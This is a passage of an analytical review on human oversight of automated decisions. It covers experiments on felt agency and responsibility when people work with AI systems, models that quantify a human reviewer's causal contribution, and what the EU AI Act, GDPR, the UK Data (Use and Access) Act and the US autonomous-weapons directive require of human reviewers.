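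Participants in the single-option group could reject the action, but they did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions. Rejecting it could not save the drone, which may explain why having a second button did not make people feel they had a choice. This suggests that the number of buttons on the officer's screen would be a poor predictor of how responsible she feels.

*Give Me a Choice* by Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024), a longer report on the same experiment, shows that the effect of restricting people to one option took time to develop. After the first video, the single-option group rated its autonomy at 4.3 out of 7, and the other groups were at most 0.5 points higher. After the tenth, the single-option group's rating was 3.9, and the other groups' ratings were 4.4 to 4.8. The gap in how meaningful people found the work also grew. The session typically lasted 40 minutes, so these results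 may underestimate the effect on someone who does such work for years.

Restricting people to one option also made them choose faster and more accurately, as one would expect with a perfect AI system. Among participants with at least two options, those who felt more autonomous were more accurate, by about five percentage points for each point on the autonomy scale. Faas and colleagues treat this as a sign that motivation matters for performance, but people may also feel more autonomous because their choices turn out to be correct.

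It is less clear who or what participants held responsible instead. According to the abstract of the 2026 paper, judgements about the AI and its developer did not change between conditions. But the paper's results include a significant difference between the single-option and six-option groups in how responsible they thought the AI was, and no significant difference for the developer.

The questionnaire came closer to measuring accountability than those in the other three studies, because it also asked participants how much they were to blame for the crash and how much they should be punished. The 2026 paper lists these questions but does not report the answers, which would in any case have been participants' own opinions.

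### Explaining the differences

The table compares what the studies found and the main weakness of each as evidence of divergence.

| Task | Implicit measure | What people reported | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructing a computer | Specific instructions had no detectable effect | They caused the outcome if they chose the direction | No passive baseline, so the study cannot show an absence of binding |
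| Sharing a task with Bobby | Binding was slightly stronger when he could act | Less control when he could act | Weak evidence on binding, and no difference between Bobby acting and watching |
| Deciding whether to attack | Agency was higher in moral trials | Less responsibility with either AI | The two results come from different comparisons |
| Choosing from narrowed options | None | Less responsibility with a single option | The groups also differed in how many mistakes they had made |

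Only the studies of instructions and of Bobby show the same change affecting an implicit and an explicit measure differently. Researchers have offered several explanations for such results.

One explanation is that the measures reflect separate processes, as the two-step account proposes. This fits the effect of specific instructions well. Pressing an arrow key involves much the same movement as pressing the space bar, but only the person who presses the arrow key knows that she chose the direction.

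In *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) analysed interval estimates from 41 students who used a motorised arm to press a virtual button and then heard a tone. The students controlled the cursor alone, with another student, or with a computer that picked a button at random and pulled their hand towards it. At the end, they rated their agency in each condition from −3 to 3.

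| Who controlled the cursor | Average agency rating | Average estimate of the interval (true average 500 ms) |
|---|---|---|
| The student alone | 2.6 | 495 ms |
| Two students | 0.2 | 518 ms |
| The student and a computer | −2.2 | 488 ms |

The students reported far less agency when they shared control with the computer than when they acted alone, but their average interval estimates did not differ significantly. Woolford and Suzuki suggest that binding mainly reflects how well people can predict a movement's effects, whether or not they intended the movement. The averages hide some differences, however, because students who shared control overestimated short intervals and underestimated long ones, and these errors partly cancelled out.

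The two measures were also partly related. When two students shared the cursor, those who said they had pressed the button intentionally showed stronger binding than those who said they had not. The separate-processes explanation therefore has to allow some connection between feeling and judgement. It also predicts only that the measures can differ, so it cannot explain why binding would become stronger when Bobby was able to act.

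Le and colleagues suggest that this result comes from a need to distinguish oneself from others. They argue that when a partner might act, people automatically track their own actions more closely, which strengthens binding, but they also wonder what the partner will do, which makes them feel less in control. A related explanation is that participants had more choice with Bobby, because they could leave the circle to him. Earlier research had found stronger binding when people have more choice.

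Both ideas predict stronger binding when Bobby is active than when Bobby watches, but the second experiment did not find this. Woolford and Suzuki's computer partner interfered with people's movements much more directly, and average binding was no stronger with it. That is only indirect evidence against the idea, because both partners in their task moved the same cursor at the same time, whereas in Le and colleagues' task only one partner could stop the circle.

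The procedure adds to the uncertainty because, after each trial, a message told participants who had stopped the circle before they reproduced the interval. Conscious knowledge of who had acted could therefore have influenced the supposedly automatic measure. Researchers could test the self-other explanation by collecting the interval estimates before showing the message and varying how easy it is to tell who acted. If the explanation is right, binding should change most when people can easily confuse their own actions with their partner's.

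A more sceptical explanation is that the measures are unreliable. All the interval studies described here asked participants to estimate or reproduce intervals, and *Influence of arousal on intentional binding* cites a meta-analysis that found larger effects with the clock method. Participants in the studies of instructions and of Bobby also worked online, on their own computers. Didion and colleagues cite research suggesting that online measurements of binding are valid, but *Explicit and implicit sense of agency in depersonalisation experiences*, another online study, did not replicate an earlier result and suggested differences in method as the reason.

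There is some evidence in favour of the measures. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding* found that the time reports behind binding scores were fairly consistent within each condition of a clock experiment, at 0.76 to 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But a binding score is a difference between two such reports, and subtraction can remove much of what is consistent about a person while keeping the noise. If both reports vary equally between people, the reliability of the difference is:

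(average reliability of the two reports − correlation between them) ÷ (1 − correlation between them)

For key presses, the two reliabilities were 0.83 and 0.76, averaging 0.795. If the reports correlated at 0.7, an invented but plausible figure, the binding score's reliability would be (0.795 − 0.7) ÷ (1 − 0.7), or only about 0.32.

This unreliability can explain why binding rarely correlates with ratings across people, and why an experiment might miss a small effect of specific instructions. It doesn't easily explain why binding became stronger with Bobby in two experiments, because random noise could weaken average binding as easily as strengthen it. Separate processes combined with noisy measurement would account for most of the results. The claim that a machine partner strengthens the feeling of agency while weakening the judgement of it needs better evidence than a combined Bayes factor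 of 3.

In their explicit answers, people tended to report more agency or responsibility when they had reason to believe that their own choice mattered, a pattern that requires no theory of hidden processes. They had such a reason when they chose a direction, had no partner to rescue them, decided without an AI's input, or had other actions they could have tried. In the drone experiment, this belief was false for everyone at the tenth video, so the ratings could not have followed real differences in power. To find out whether felt responsibility ever follows such differences, researchers would have to show everyone the same options and vary how much the choice changes the outcome.

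## Measuring what the person contributed

To judge whether a benefits officer feels too much or too little responsibility, we need a standard, and one possible standard is her causal contribution to the outcome. In the drone experiment, a participant's contribution to the final crash was easy to establish because no choice could have prevented it. Contribution is harder to establish when an officer and a software system have jointly settled thousands of claims.

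*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a way to calculate a person's causal responsibility, meaning her actual influence on the outcomes. The paper distinguishes this from role responsibility, meaning the duties an organisation assigns to her. An officer may have the duty to decide every case and still have little influence on which payments stop.

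### A share of the uncertainty

The model relies on entropy, which in information theory is a measure of uncertainty. Imagine having to guess whether the next payment will stop. If half of all payments stop, this is as hard as predicting a fair coin, and the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two possible outcomes. If only 10% stop, "it will continue" is a fairly safe guess, and the entropy is 0.47 bits. If none ever stop, the entropy is zero. Where *p* is the proportion of payments that stop, the formula is:

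H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

With *p* = 0.1, this comes to 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15, or about 0.47.

Now suppose the guesser learns what the software recommended for the next file. If the officer always follows the software, the guesser knows the outcome and no uncertainty remains. If she sometimes departs from it, some uncertainty remains, and Douer and Meyer attribute this to her. Her share is the remaining uncertainty divided by the original uncertainty:

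share = H(Z|Y) ÷ H(Z)

Here *Z* is the final action, *Y* is the software's recommendation, and H(Z|Y) is the average uncertainty about *Z* for someone who knows *Y*. Douer and Meyer write this as H(Z/Y), but their slash does not mean division.

Suppose the software recommends stopping half of the payments and continuing the rest, and the officer departs equally often from both kinds of recommendation. Half of the payments then stop no matter how often she departs, so H(Z) is 1 and her share is H(Z|Y).

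| Recommendations she departs from | Her share |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1 |

An officer's share can be much larger than the percentage of decisions she changes. If she changes one decision in ten, her share is almost half, because even occasional departures make the result of each file much harder to predict. Her share also depends on which recommendations she overturns. If she overturns 10% of the recommendations to stop but never overturns a recommendation to continue, her share is only 0.24.

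This is a simplified version for systems that only show the person a classification or recommendation. In the general version, *Y* includes everything the system contributed: the data it collected, its analysis and the action it selected. Both versions assume that the person and the system behave consistently over time. If the officer gets tired or learns to trust the software, one number for the whole year would not show the change.

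Douer and Meyer also calculate what the person's share would be if she made the best possible use of the system. They assume that she knows how accurate it is, has independent evidence, and wants the same results as its designers. Her share then falls as the system gets better and rises as she gets better. In their example of an autonomous weapon, the operator's share is below 20% once the system is more than twice as good as the operator at distinguishing targets from other objects. The share is the same whether the operator must approve each attack or may only veto it. That result depends on ignoring time pressure and people's tendency to accept a default, so it doesn't show that the two arrangements are equivalent in an office.

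### Comparing real and perceived contributions

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested these predictions with 60 students. Participants acted as quality inspectors, accepting or rejecting factory items. Each item appeared as a rectangle, and defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped. A light also turned red if a classification system classified the item as defective and green if not. Participants gained a point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good item and two for accepting a defective one.

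Each participant worked with a weak system, which was right 69% of the time, and a strong one, which was right 87% of the time. They made 100 decisions with each, the first 50 for practice. The researchers varied how much the lengths overlapped so that half of the participants were about as good at the task as the weak system and the other half were about as good as the strong one. The table compares the share an ideal decision-maker would have had with the average share calculated from what participants did.

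| Participant | System | Ideal share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% |

The gap was largest for weak participants with the strong system, who contributed far more than they should have. They would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light. A second experiment, with 30 students who were all weak at the task, produced nearly the same result (43%). That experiment also included an equally discriminating system tuned to miss almost no defects, so about half of its red lights were false alarms. Participants' share with that system was 85%, against an ideal of 73%. A person's contribution therefore depends on how cautious the designers made the system as well as on how good it is.

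Douer and Meyer conclude that weak participants overestimated their own abilities, but this is probably not the whole explanation. In a later experiment with the same task, participants relied too little on the strong system even though they rated its ability at 5.3 or 6.1 out of 7, depending on which system they had used first, and their own at only 3.9. They seem to have known that the system was better but not how far to defer to it. Some of their departures may also have been inconsistency, which raises the person's measured share just as useful knowledge does.

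To measure what they call subjective responsibility, Douer and Meyer asked participants whether they had used the system's indications, whether they had relied on them more than on their own abilities, and whether they could have done as well without the system. These questions are about reliance, and a participant could report relying heavily on the system yet still feel accountable for every mistake.

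Average ratings closely followed average measured shares, with a correlation of 0.94 across the six combinations of participant and system in the two experiments. Douer and Meyer conclude that people judged their contribution "quite accurately", but they compared the two only after normalising them (putting both on a common scale). This comparison can show that people's ratings rose and fell with their real contribution, but not whether they overestimated or underestimated their share, because normalising removes any error that affects every rating equally. The normalised values were identical in the second experiment, but it had only two conditions. The usual methods of normalising turn any two averages into the same pair of numbers, so the match was guaranteed once the average rating and the average measured share were both higher for the same system.

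Participants also rated their agreement with the statement that a person aided by the system "remains responsible for the classification process". In the first experiment, weak participants rated their own contribution with the strong system at 2.5 out of 7, but their average agreement with this statement was 4.3. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but the answers fit the possibility that people regard someone as responsible for a process even when she contributed little to it.

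*Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2020) describes the later experiment, which examined how such contributions appear to an observer. In each of 30 pairs of students, one did the inspection task while the other sat behind and watched. All the students doing the task were weak at it. Their measured share of the contribution was 81% with the weak system and 49% with the strong one, compared with ideal shares of 69% and 12%. Both students in each pair then rated how much the one doing the task had contributed.

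| Who gave the rating | With the weak system | With the strong system |
|---|---|---|
| The person doing the task | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| The observer | 4.2 | 3.1 |

Observers noticed that the person contributed less when the system was stronger, but their ratings reflected this difference less than the users' own ratings did. Douer and Meyer warn that managers may therefore blame users who were right to trust a good system. They cite their study of a factory control room, where managers held operators more responsible for bad outcomes than the model justified. The warning is reasonable, but the experiment with pairs does not test it directly, because observers rated reliance over a whole block of decisions and did not say whom they would blame for an error. The experiment also does not show whose ratings were more accurate, since a score of 2.5 or 3.1 out of 7 does not correspond to any particular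 share of the contribution.

### Random and careful officers

The share measures how unpredictable the final action is to someone who knows the recommendation. It does not measure whether the person improved anything.

Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Half the wrong recommendations and half the right ones are to stop, and the rest are to continue. One officer reads the files and corrects all 100 errors. Another rolls a ten-sided die for each file and reverses the recommendation whenever it lands on 1. On average, the second officer corrects ten errors and reverses 90 good recommendations, which leaves 180 wrong decisions. Both officers reverse 10% of the recommendations, so both have a share of 0.47.

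Now suppose that all 1,000 recommendations are right. A careful officer checks each file and agrees every time, though she would have refused any recommendation she found to be wrong. Her share is zero, and so is the share of a colleague who approves everything unread. An officer who did the opposite of every recommendation would also have a share of zero, because anyone who knew the recommendation could predict what she would do.

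The result also depends on which files are counted. Suppose the software examines 10,000 claims, recommends stopping payment on 1,000 and sends only those files to an officer, who rejects 10% of the recommendations. Her share is 0.11 across all 10,000 claims but 1 across the files she saw, because the recommendation in those files was always to stop, so knowing it removes no uncertainty about the outcome. Her share across those files would still be 1 if she had rejected only one recommendation.

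The measure is still useful for its main purpose, comparing designs before anyone builds them. If the officer's expected share is close to zero across all claims, the outcomes would be nearly the same without her. The measure doesn't show whether this is because the software is rarely wrong or because she rarely checks its recommendations. To find out, the agency could plant known errors among the recommendations and count how many she catches.

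### A single decision

Entropy describes a pattern over many decisions, but a family complaining about a stopped payment is concerned with only one. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) therefore adds two measures for a single event.

One is the person's share of the information behind the decision. It requires three estimates of how likely something is: one from the system's output alone, one from the person's own evidence alone, and one from both combined. The further the combined estimate is from the system's, and the closer it is to her own, the larger her share:

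share of information = D(combined, system) ÷ [D(combined, system) + D(combined, own)]

*D* is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical estimates and at most 1. In Douer and Meyer's example, a system raises an alarm. The probability of a real problem is 72% based on the alarm alone, 1% based on the person's own observation alone, and 8% based on the best combination of the two. The combined estimate is at a distance of 0.58 from the alarm-only estimate and 0.16 from the person's, so the person supplied 79% of the information. She ignores the alarm, but the problem turns out to be real.

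The other measure, reasonableness, compares the expected value of what she did with that of the best action available, given what she knew. Ignoring the alarm had the highest expected value, so it scores 1 despite the bad result.

These measures distinguish the careful officer from the colleague who reads nothing. If the careful officer's own evidence supports the recommendation as strongly as the software's output does, her share of the information is 0.5. The colleague used no evidence of her own, so her share is zero. But reasonableness depends only on the information a person had, even if she should have obtained more. If the software is reliable enough, approving an unread file is the best action for someone who knows only the recommendation. The colleague can therefore get a perfect score for reasonableness because she neglected to open the file, even though her share of the information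 is the lowest possible.

Another technical weakness of the reasonableness score is that it depends on the units, because it is calculated from an exponential of the difference in expected value. If approving is worse than refusing by a quarter of a point, approving scores 0.78. Expressing the same values in hundredths of a point makes the difference 25 and the score practically zero.

### What would have happened otherwise

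Another way to measure a person's contribution is by how close she came to being decisive. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) defines a person's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for the outcome to depend on her. If a candidate wins a vote by 6 to 5, each supporter is decisive, so *N* is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If the vote is 11 to 0, five others would have had to switch before one supporter's vote mattered, so each has a degree of 1/6.

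If a payment stops only when the officer approves the stop, her approval is decisive and her degree of responsibility is 1. The table compares this with the other measures for five officers. It assumes that the recommendations are evenly split and that any evidence an officer gathers is as strong as the software's.

| Officer | Entropy share over many files | Share of the information for one approved file | Degree of responsibility for one stopped payment |
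|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every file and rightly agrees each time | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Approves everything unread | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrects the 10% that are wrong | 0.47 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Reverses 10% at random | 0.47 | 0 | 1 |
| Approves, but the payment would have stopped anyway | 0 | 0 | ½ |

The careful officer's degree of responsibility is 1, which reflects her power to refuse, while her entropy share of zero does not. But the degree is also 1 for every other officer who could have refused. The last officer's degree is ½ because her click would have been decisive with one change, switching off the automatic stop. The measure therefore assigns her some responsibility even though she had no actual power over the payment.

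These degrees can add up to more than 1. If the officer would have continued the payment had the software recommended it, then the recommendation was also decisive, and its degree is 1 too. Douer and Meyer object that the measure applies only to a known set of actions and a known outcome, whereas designers need an average over future cases. Their objection is a reason to use the two measures for different purposes rather than to prefer one in general.

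Chockler and Halpern deal with knowledge separately by defining a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person should expect her action to have, given what she believes before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

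Suppose the officer approves a file unread, believing there is a 5% chance that the family is entitled to the money. Her degree of blame for wrongly stopping the payment is 0.05. If opening the file would have raised that probability to 95%, her degree of blame is 0.95 when calculated from what she should have known. Chockler and Halpern note that what someone should have known may matter more in legal arguments. Choosing between 0.05 and 0.95 requires deciding whether she had a duty to open the file, which no formula can determine.

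*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) divides responsibility using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a result among those who produced it. The calculation adds participants one at a time, records how much each raises the probability of the outcome, and averages these increases over every possible order. It assumes that anyone not yet added does everything possible to prevent the outcome.

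Their example is two cars that fail to brake at an icy junction. If they had braked, one car would have failed to stop 20% of the time and the other 60%. The car with the better chance of stopping has a responsibility of 0.64, and the other has 0.24. These add up to 0.88 rather than 1 because there was a 12% chance of a crash even if both had braked.

In the benefits case, suppose a payment is wrongly stopped only if the software recommends stopping it and the officer approves. Either could have prevented the error, so each has a share of ½. If the officer's refusals have no effect, her share is 0. Chockler and Halpern's formula gives her ½, which is less plausible. If the software overrides 80% of her refusals, her share is 0.1 and the software's is 0.9.

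But an officer with ten seconds per file would still get ½, because she could have prevented the error by refusing every recommendation. The calculation reflects her power to stop the payment, not her chance of recognising that she should. The shares also depend on which contributors are included. If the error needed a manager's impossible deadline as well as the recommendation and the approval, each of the three gets ⅓, so the officer's share falls even though she did nothing differently.

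### Reading the numbers as accountability

These measures can inform a judgement about moral accountability but cannot replace it. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, which they think moral questions require. Mu and Najib likewise say they are not formalising moral responsibility. The review *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* reports that Chockler and Halpern's measure predicts well how people assign responsibility to individuals in groups, but those people could be wrong, as respondents to surveys about blame could be.

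The calculation can use a duty as its baseline. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025) do this for robots and vehicles in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*. They compare what an agent did with what the norms of the situation required, and measure how far the difference restricted another agent's options. For the officer, this would mean comparing what she did, which was to approve without reading, with a proper check. We have to decide what she ought to have done before making the calculation, so the calculation cannot be used to determine it.

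A low share is therefore ambiguous. It may support the officer's excuse if the agency gave her no workable way to change the outcome, but it may also be low because she stopped reading her files. If the share measured her accountability, she could escape blame by neglecting more of her work.

Blame also should not be measured in shares, because it has no fixed total. If a manager sets a reckless target and an officer skips a check she had time to make, both may be fully to blame for the family's loss, and discovering the manager's fault does not halve the officer's blame. Douer and Meyer compare their model to the legal doctrine of comparative responsibility, under which courts divide damages by percentage. Percentages work there because the compensation is a fixed sum.

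## What laws and policies ask of the human reviewer

Whether the benefits officer had a duty to open the file depends partly on the rules that apply to her office. Such rules can require an agency to ensure a capacity (for example, the officer has a "refuse" button that works), an act (she opens each file), a responsible person (someone is appointed to answer for mistakes) or a state of mind (she understands what the software cannot do). An agency can meet one of these requirements without meeting the others. For example, a working "refuse" button meets the first requirement even if the officer never clicks it.

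### The EU's AI Act

Most of the duties in the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, concern "high-risk" systems. These include systems that public authorities use to decide whether to grant, reduce or revoke essential benefits, so the officer's software would normally count as high-risk. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it (here, the agency).

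Article 14 deals with human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an official copy of the text, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially risks that remain despite the Act's other requirements. The provider must supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

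- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar.

Nearly all of these are capacities. If the officer has everything on the list and still approves files unread, neither she nor the provider has broken Article 14. The article gives her no personal duty to use what the provider supplied.

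Article 14 does require people to verify the result when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, for example by matching faces in camera footage. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. It also does not apply to the officer's work, where one person's approval is enough.

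The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. Under paragraph 2, the agency must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". An officer with ten seconds per file arguably lacks the necessary support, but the article does not mention time and leaves the agency free to organise its own resources. The agency must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell people that it is using a high-risk system in decisions about them.

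Article 26 does not require the agency to tell the family who reviewed their case. Article 86 gives people affected by many high-risk systems a right to an explanation, but they have to seek it from the deployer, so the agency, rather than the officer, owes the family an explanation under the Act.

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to apply to systems like the officer's from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The dates are now:

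| Type of high-risk system | Date |
|---|---|
| Systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act, including public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A system that was on the market before the relevant date is normally exempt unless its design changes significantly, but public authorities and their suppliers must comply by August 2030 in any case. A system counts as on the market from the date the supplier first sold that model, even if a particular agency bought it later. If the officer's software first went on sale in November 2027, another agency could install an unchanged copy in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to comply.

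Deployers already have a weaker duty to take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", but under the July 2026 amendment to the Act they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The agency might therefore comply by running a suitable course, even if the officer finishes it without understanding automation bias.

### Data protection law and the "token gesture"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented to it. If the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still obtain human intervention,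 express a view and contest the decision.

A human reviewer can therefore matter both before and after the payment stops. If the officer takes part beforehand, the decision may not be "solely" automated, in which case Article 22 does not apply. If the software stops the payment by itself, an officer may have to step in when the family objects. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) and the law firm Shoosmiths, describes two similar roles for human review in UK law.

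An organisation could try to avoid Article 22 by paying someone to click "approve". In guidelines revised in February 2018, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that oversight must be meaningful and not just a token gesture, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. This standard covers both what reviewers are able to do and what they actually do. If an officer is free to refuse but never looks at the family's records, the decision could count as solely automated even though she clicked the button.

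In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice extended Article 22 further in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party, such as the bank, "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person. Without this rule, the credit agency could refuse to explain its calculation because it had not made the decision, and the bank usually could not explain it because it did not know how the calculation worked.

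The judgment concerns credit scores, but its reasoning could matter for benefits. If another organisation scores the claims and officers almost always stop payment when the score is high, producing the score might count as the decision. That would depend on how strongly the score determines the outcome, whether or not the officers felt they had decided. The court did not say how often a reviewer must depart from a score, so it is unclear how the court's test would treat an officer who checks every file properly and nearly always agrees because the score is nearly always right.

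### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of that version. The new provisions have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Under them, a decision counts as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which is the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. The Act does not define "meaningful" any further.

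The Act also gives organisations more freedom to make decisions without a human reviewer. Its main restriction on solely automated decisions now concerns sensitive data, such as health data. Under these provisions, an agency that uses only other data may generally let software stop payments by itself, but it must inform the family about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The Act does not require these safeguards if an officer is meaningfully involved from the start, although LOTI notes that other rules will often require human review and transparency.

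A minister can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations declaring that certain kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. This could change the legal status of the officer's click without changing what she does or experiences.

The Act has different tests for two other groups. Police and other law enforcement bodies can omit the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. For the intelligence services, the rules on "entirely automated" processing do not apply if the process gives a human being an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision. An official who always ignored that opportunity would apparently still satisfy this test, whereas "involvement" suggests that somebody must do something.

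In AI guidance that predates the Act, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, told reviewers to check a recommendation actively, weigh it against other factors and not apply it routinely. It also told organisations to give reviewers the authority to go against the recommendation. According to *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*, an analysis by the law firm Kennedys, the ICO intended to publish updated guidance in spring 2026 to reflect the new Act. In its May 2026 report, LOTI still warns against token reviews and asks for human review that is "timely, meaningful, and competent".

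### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires the armed forces to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every attack. A commentary in War on the Rocks notes that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. It argues that people should speak of human judgement rather than a human "in the loop", because "loop" wrongly implies continuous oversight, when the critical judgement is the decision to authorise force before the weapon is deployed.

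Several of the directive's requirements are meant to equip operators to judge. The controls must clearly show which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, give feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander and operator intended, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator. The armed forces must also certify that operators have been trained to exercise appropriate judgement.

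The directive also requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons to do so "with appropriate care" and to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. Many autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The directive specifies these officials' posts, which include Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Some weapons are exempt from this review, such as supervised systems that defend a base against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle alone.

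The directive also incorporates the department's ethical principles for AI, which require personnel to exercise judgement and care "while remaining responsible" for developing, deploying and using AI. "Responsible" could mean that personnel have a duty, that they are liable to blame, or both. The same ambiguity applies to the Michigan spokesperson's statement that the eligibility specialist "remains responsible".

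The directive may have changed since. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) reported that it was last updated in January 2023. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a new update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. It also made commanders and heads of agencies "responsible and accountable" for meeting obligations on free speech, surveillance and civil liberties, which places that accountability well above the operator. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that Senator Mark Kelly also added a provision to the annual defence bill in June to keep humans in authority over lethal force.

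### Does any rule require a feeling?

The table sorts the main requirements by type. The GDPR row includes the 2018 guidelines.

| Rule | Capacity | Act | Responsible person | State of mind | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | To understand, override and stop the system | Two people verify each remote biometric match | The deployer assigns overseers but need not name them publicly | Overseers can remain aware of automation bias | Reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |
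| GDPR, Article 22 | To change the decision | Considering the relevant data | None named | None | Protecting the rights of the person affected |
| UK Act | To intervene if the person affected asks | Meaningful involvement, mostly undefined | None named | None | Protecting the person's rights, freedoms and interests |
| US directive | To exercise judgement and switch functions off | Using weapons with care; senior approval of many | Senior officials, by post | Operators understand the system's limits | Preventing failures and unintended attacks, and keeping use lawful |

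The most common purposes of human review are catching errors and protecting rights. The aim of keeping someone answerable is clearest in the American documents. None of the rules lists respect for the person affected as a separate purpose, although the rights to express a view and contest a decision serve a similar purpose.

None of the texts here requires the reviewer to feel responsible or in control. The AI Act comes closest when it refers to remaining aware of automation bias, but that is awareness of a fact about how people use machines. The officer could know this fact and still feel no responsibility for the family's loss. The provider also only has to enable this awareness, so it could meet its duty with a clear warning that the officer then forgets.

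The directive's "judgment" and "care" also involve the mind, since an operator who exercises judgment has to think about whether to use force and not just press a button. But a commander can assess that judgment from what the operator checked, knew and decided, without asking how strongly the operator felt that the attack was their own action.

Policies also treat control as a matter of what people can do. The White House memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". On 30 November 2026, the UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, which is likewise a demand for control itself rather than a feeling of control.

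## Which of the three human-in-the-loop policies depend on

A policy can depend on something it never mentions. No law or directive discussed so far requires the benefits officer to feel responsible, but if officers who do not feel responsible also do not check, a rule meant to catch errors will fail. So what a policy depends on is determined by its purpose, and a requirement to involve a human can have several. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list nine roles that such a person may have:

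- correcting the system's errors
- acting as a fallback in an emergency
- giving reasons that justify the decision
- protecting the dignity of the people affected
- being accountable
- standing in for humans or human values
- slowing the process down
- keeping a job for a human being
- helping users deal with the system.

They argue that lawmakers often require a human without deciding which of these roles they mean, and that someone equipped for one role may be useless in another. A few of the roles do not depend on sense of agency, felt responsibility or moral accountability. For example, an officer slows the process down regardless of what she feels. It is less clear whether a role depends on them when its purpose is to catch errors, keep someone answerable, respect the family or take over in an emergency.

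### Catching errors

One might argue that felt responsibility is essential for catching errors:

1. Review catches errors only if reviewers check recommendations and reject the wrong ones.
2. To do this, a reviewer needs knowledge, time, authority and a motive to check.
3. Feeling responsible for the outcome gives her a motive.
4. Therefore review catches errors only if reviewers feel responsible.

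The conclusion does not follow, because professional pride or a reward for finding mistakes might also motivate the officer. The premises support only the weaker claim that felt responsibility can help an officer who already has the knowledge, time and authority she needs.

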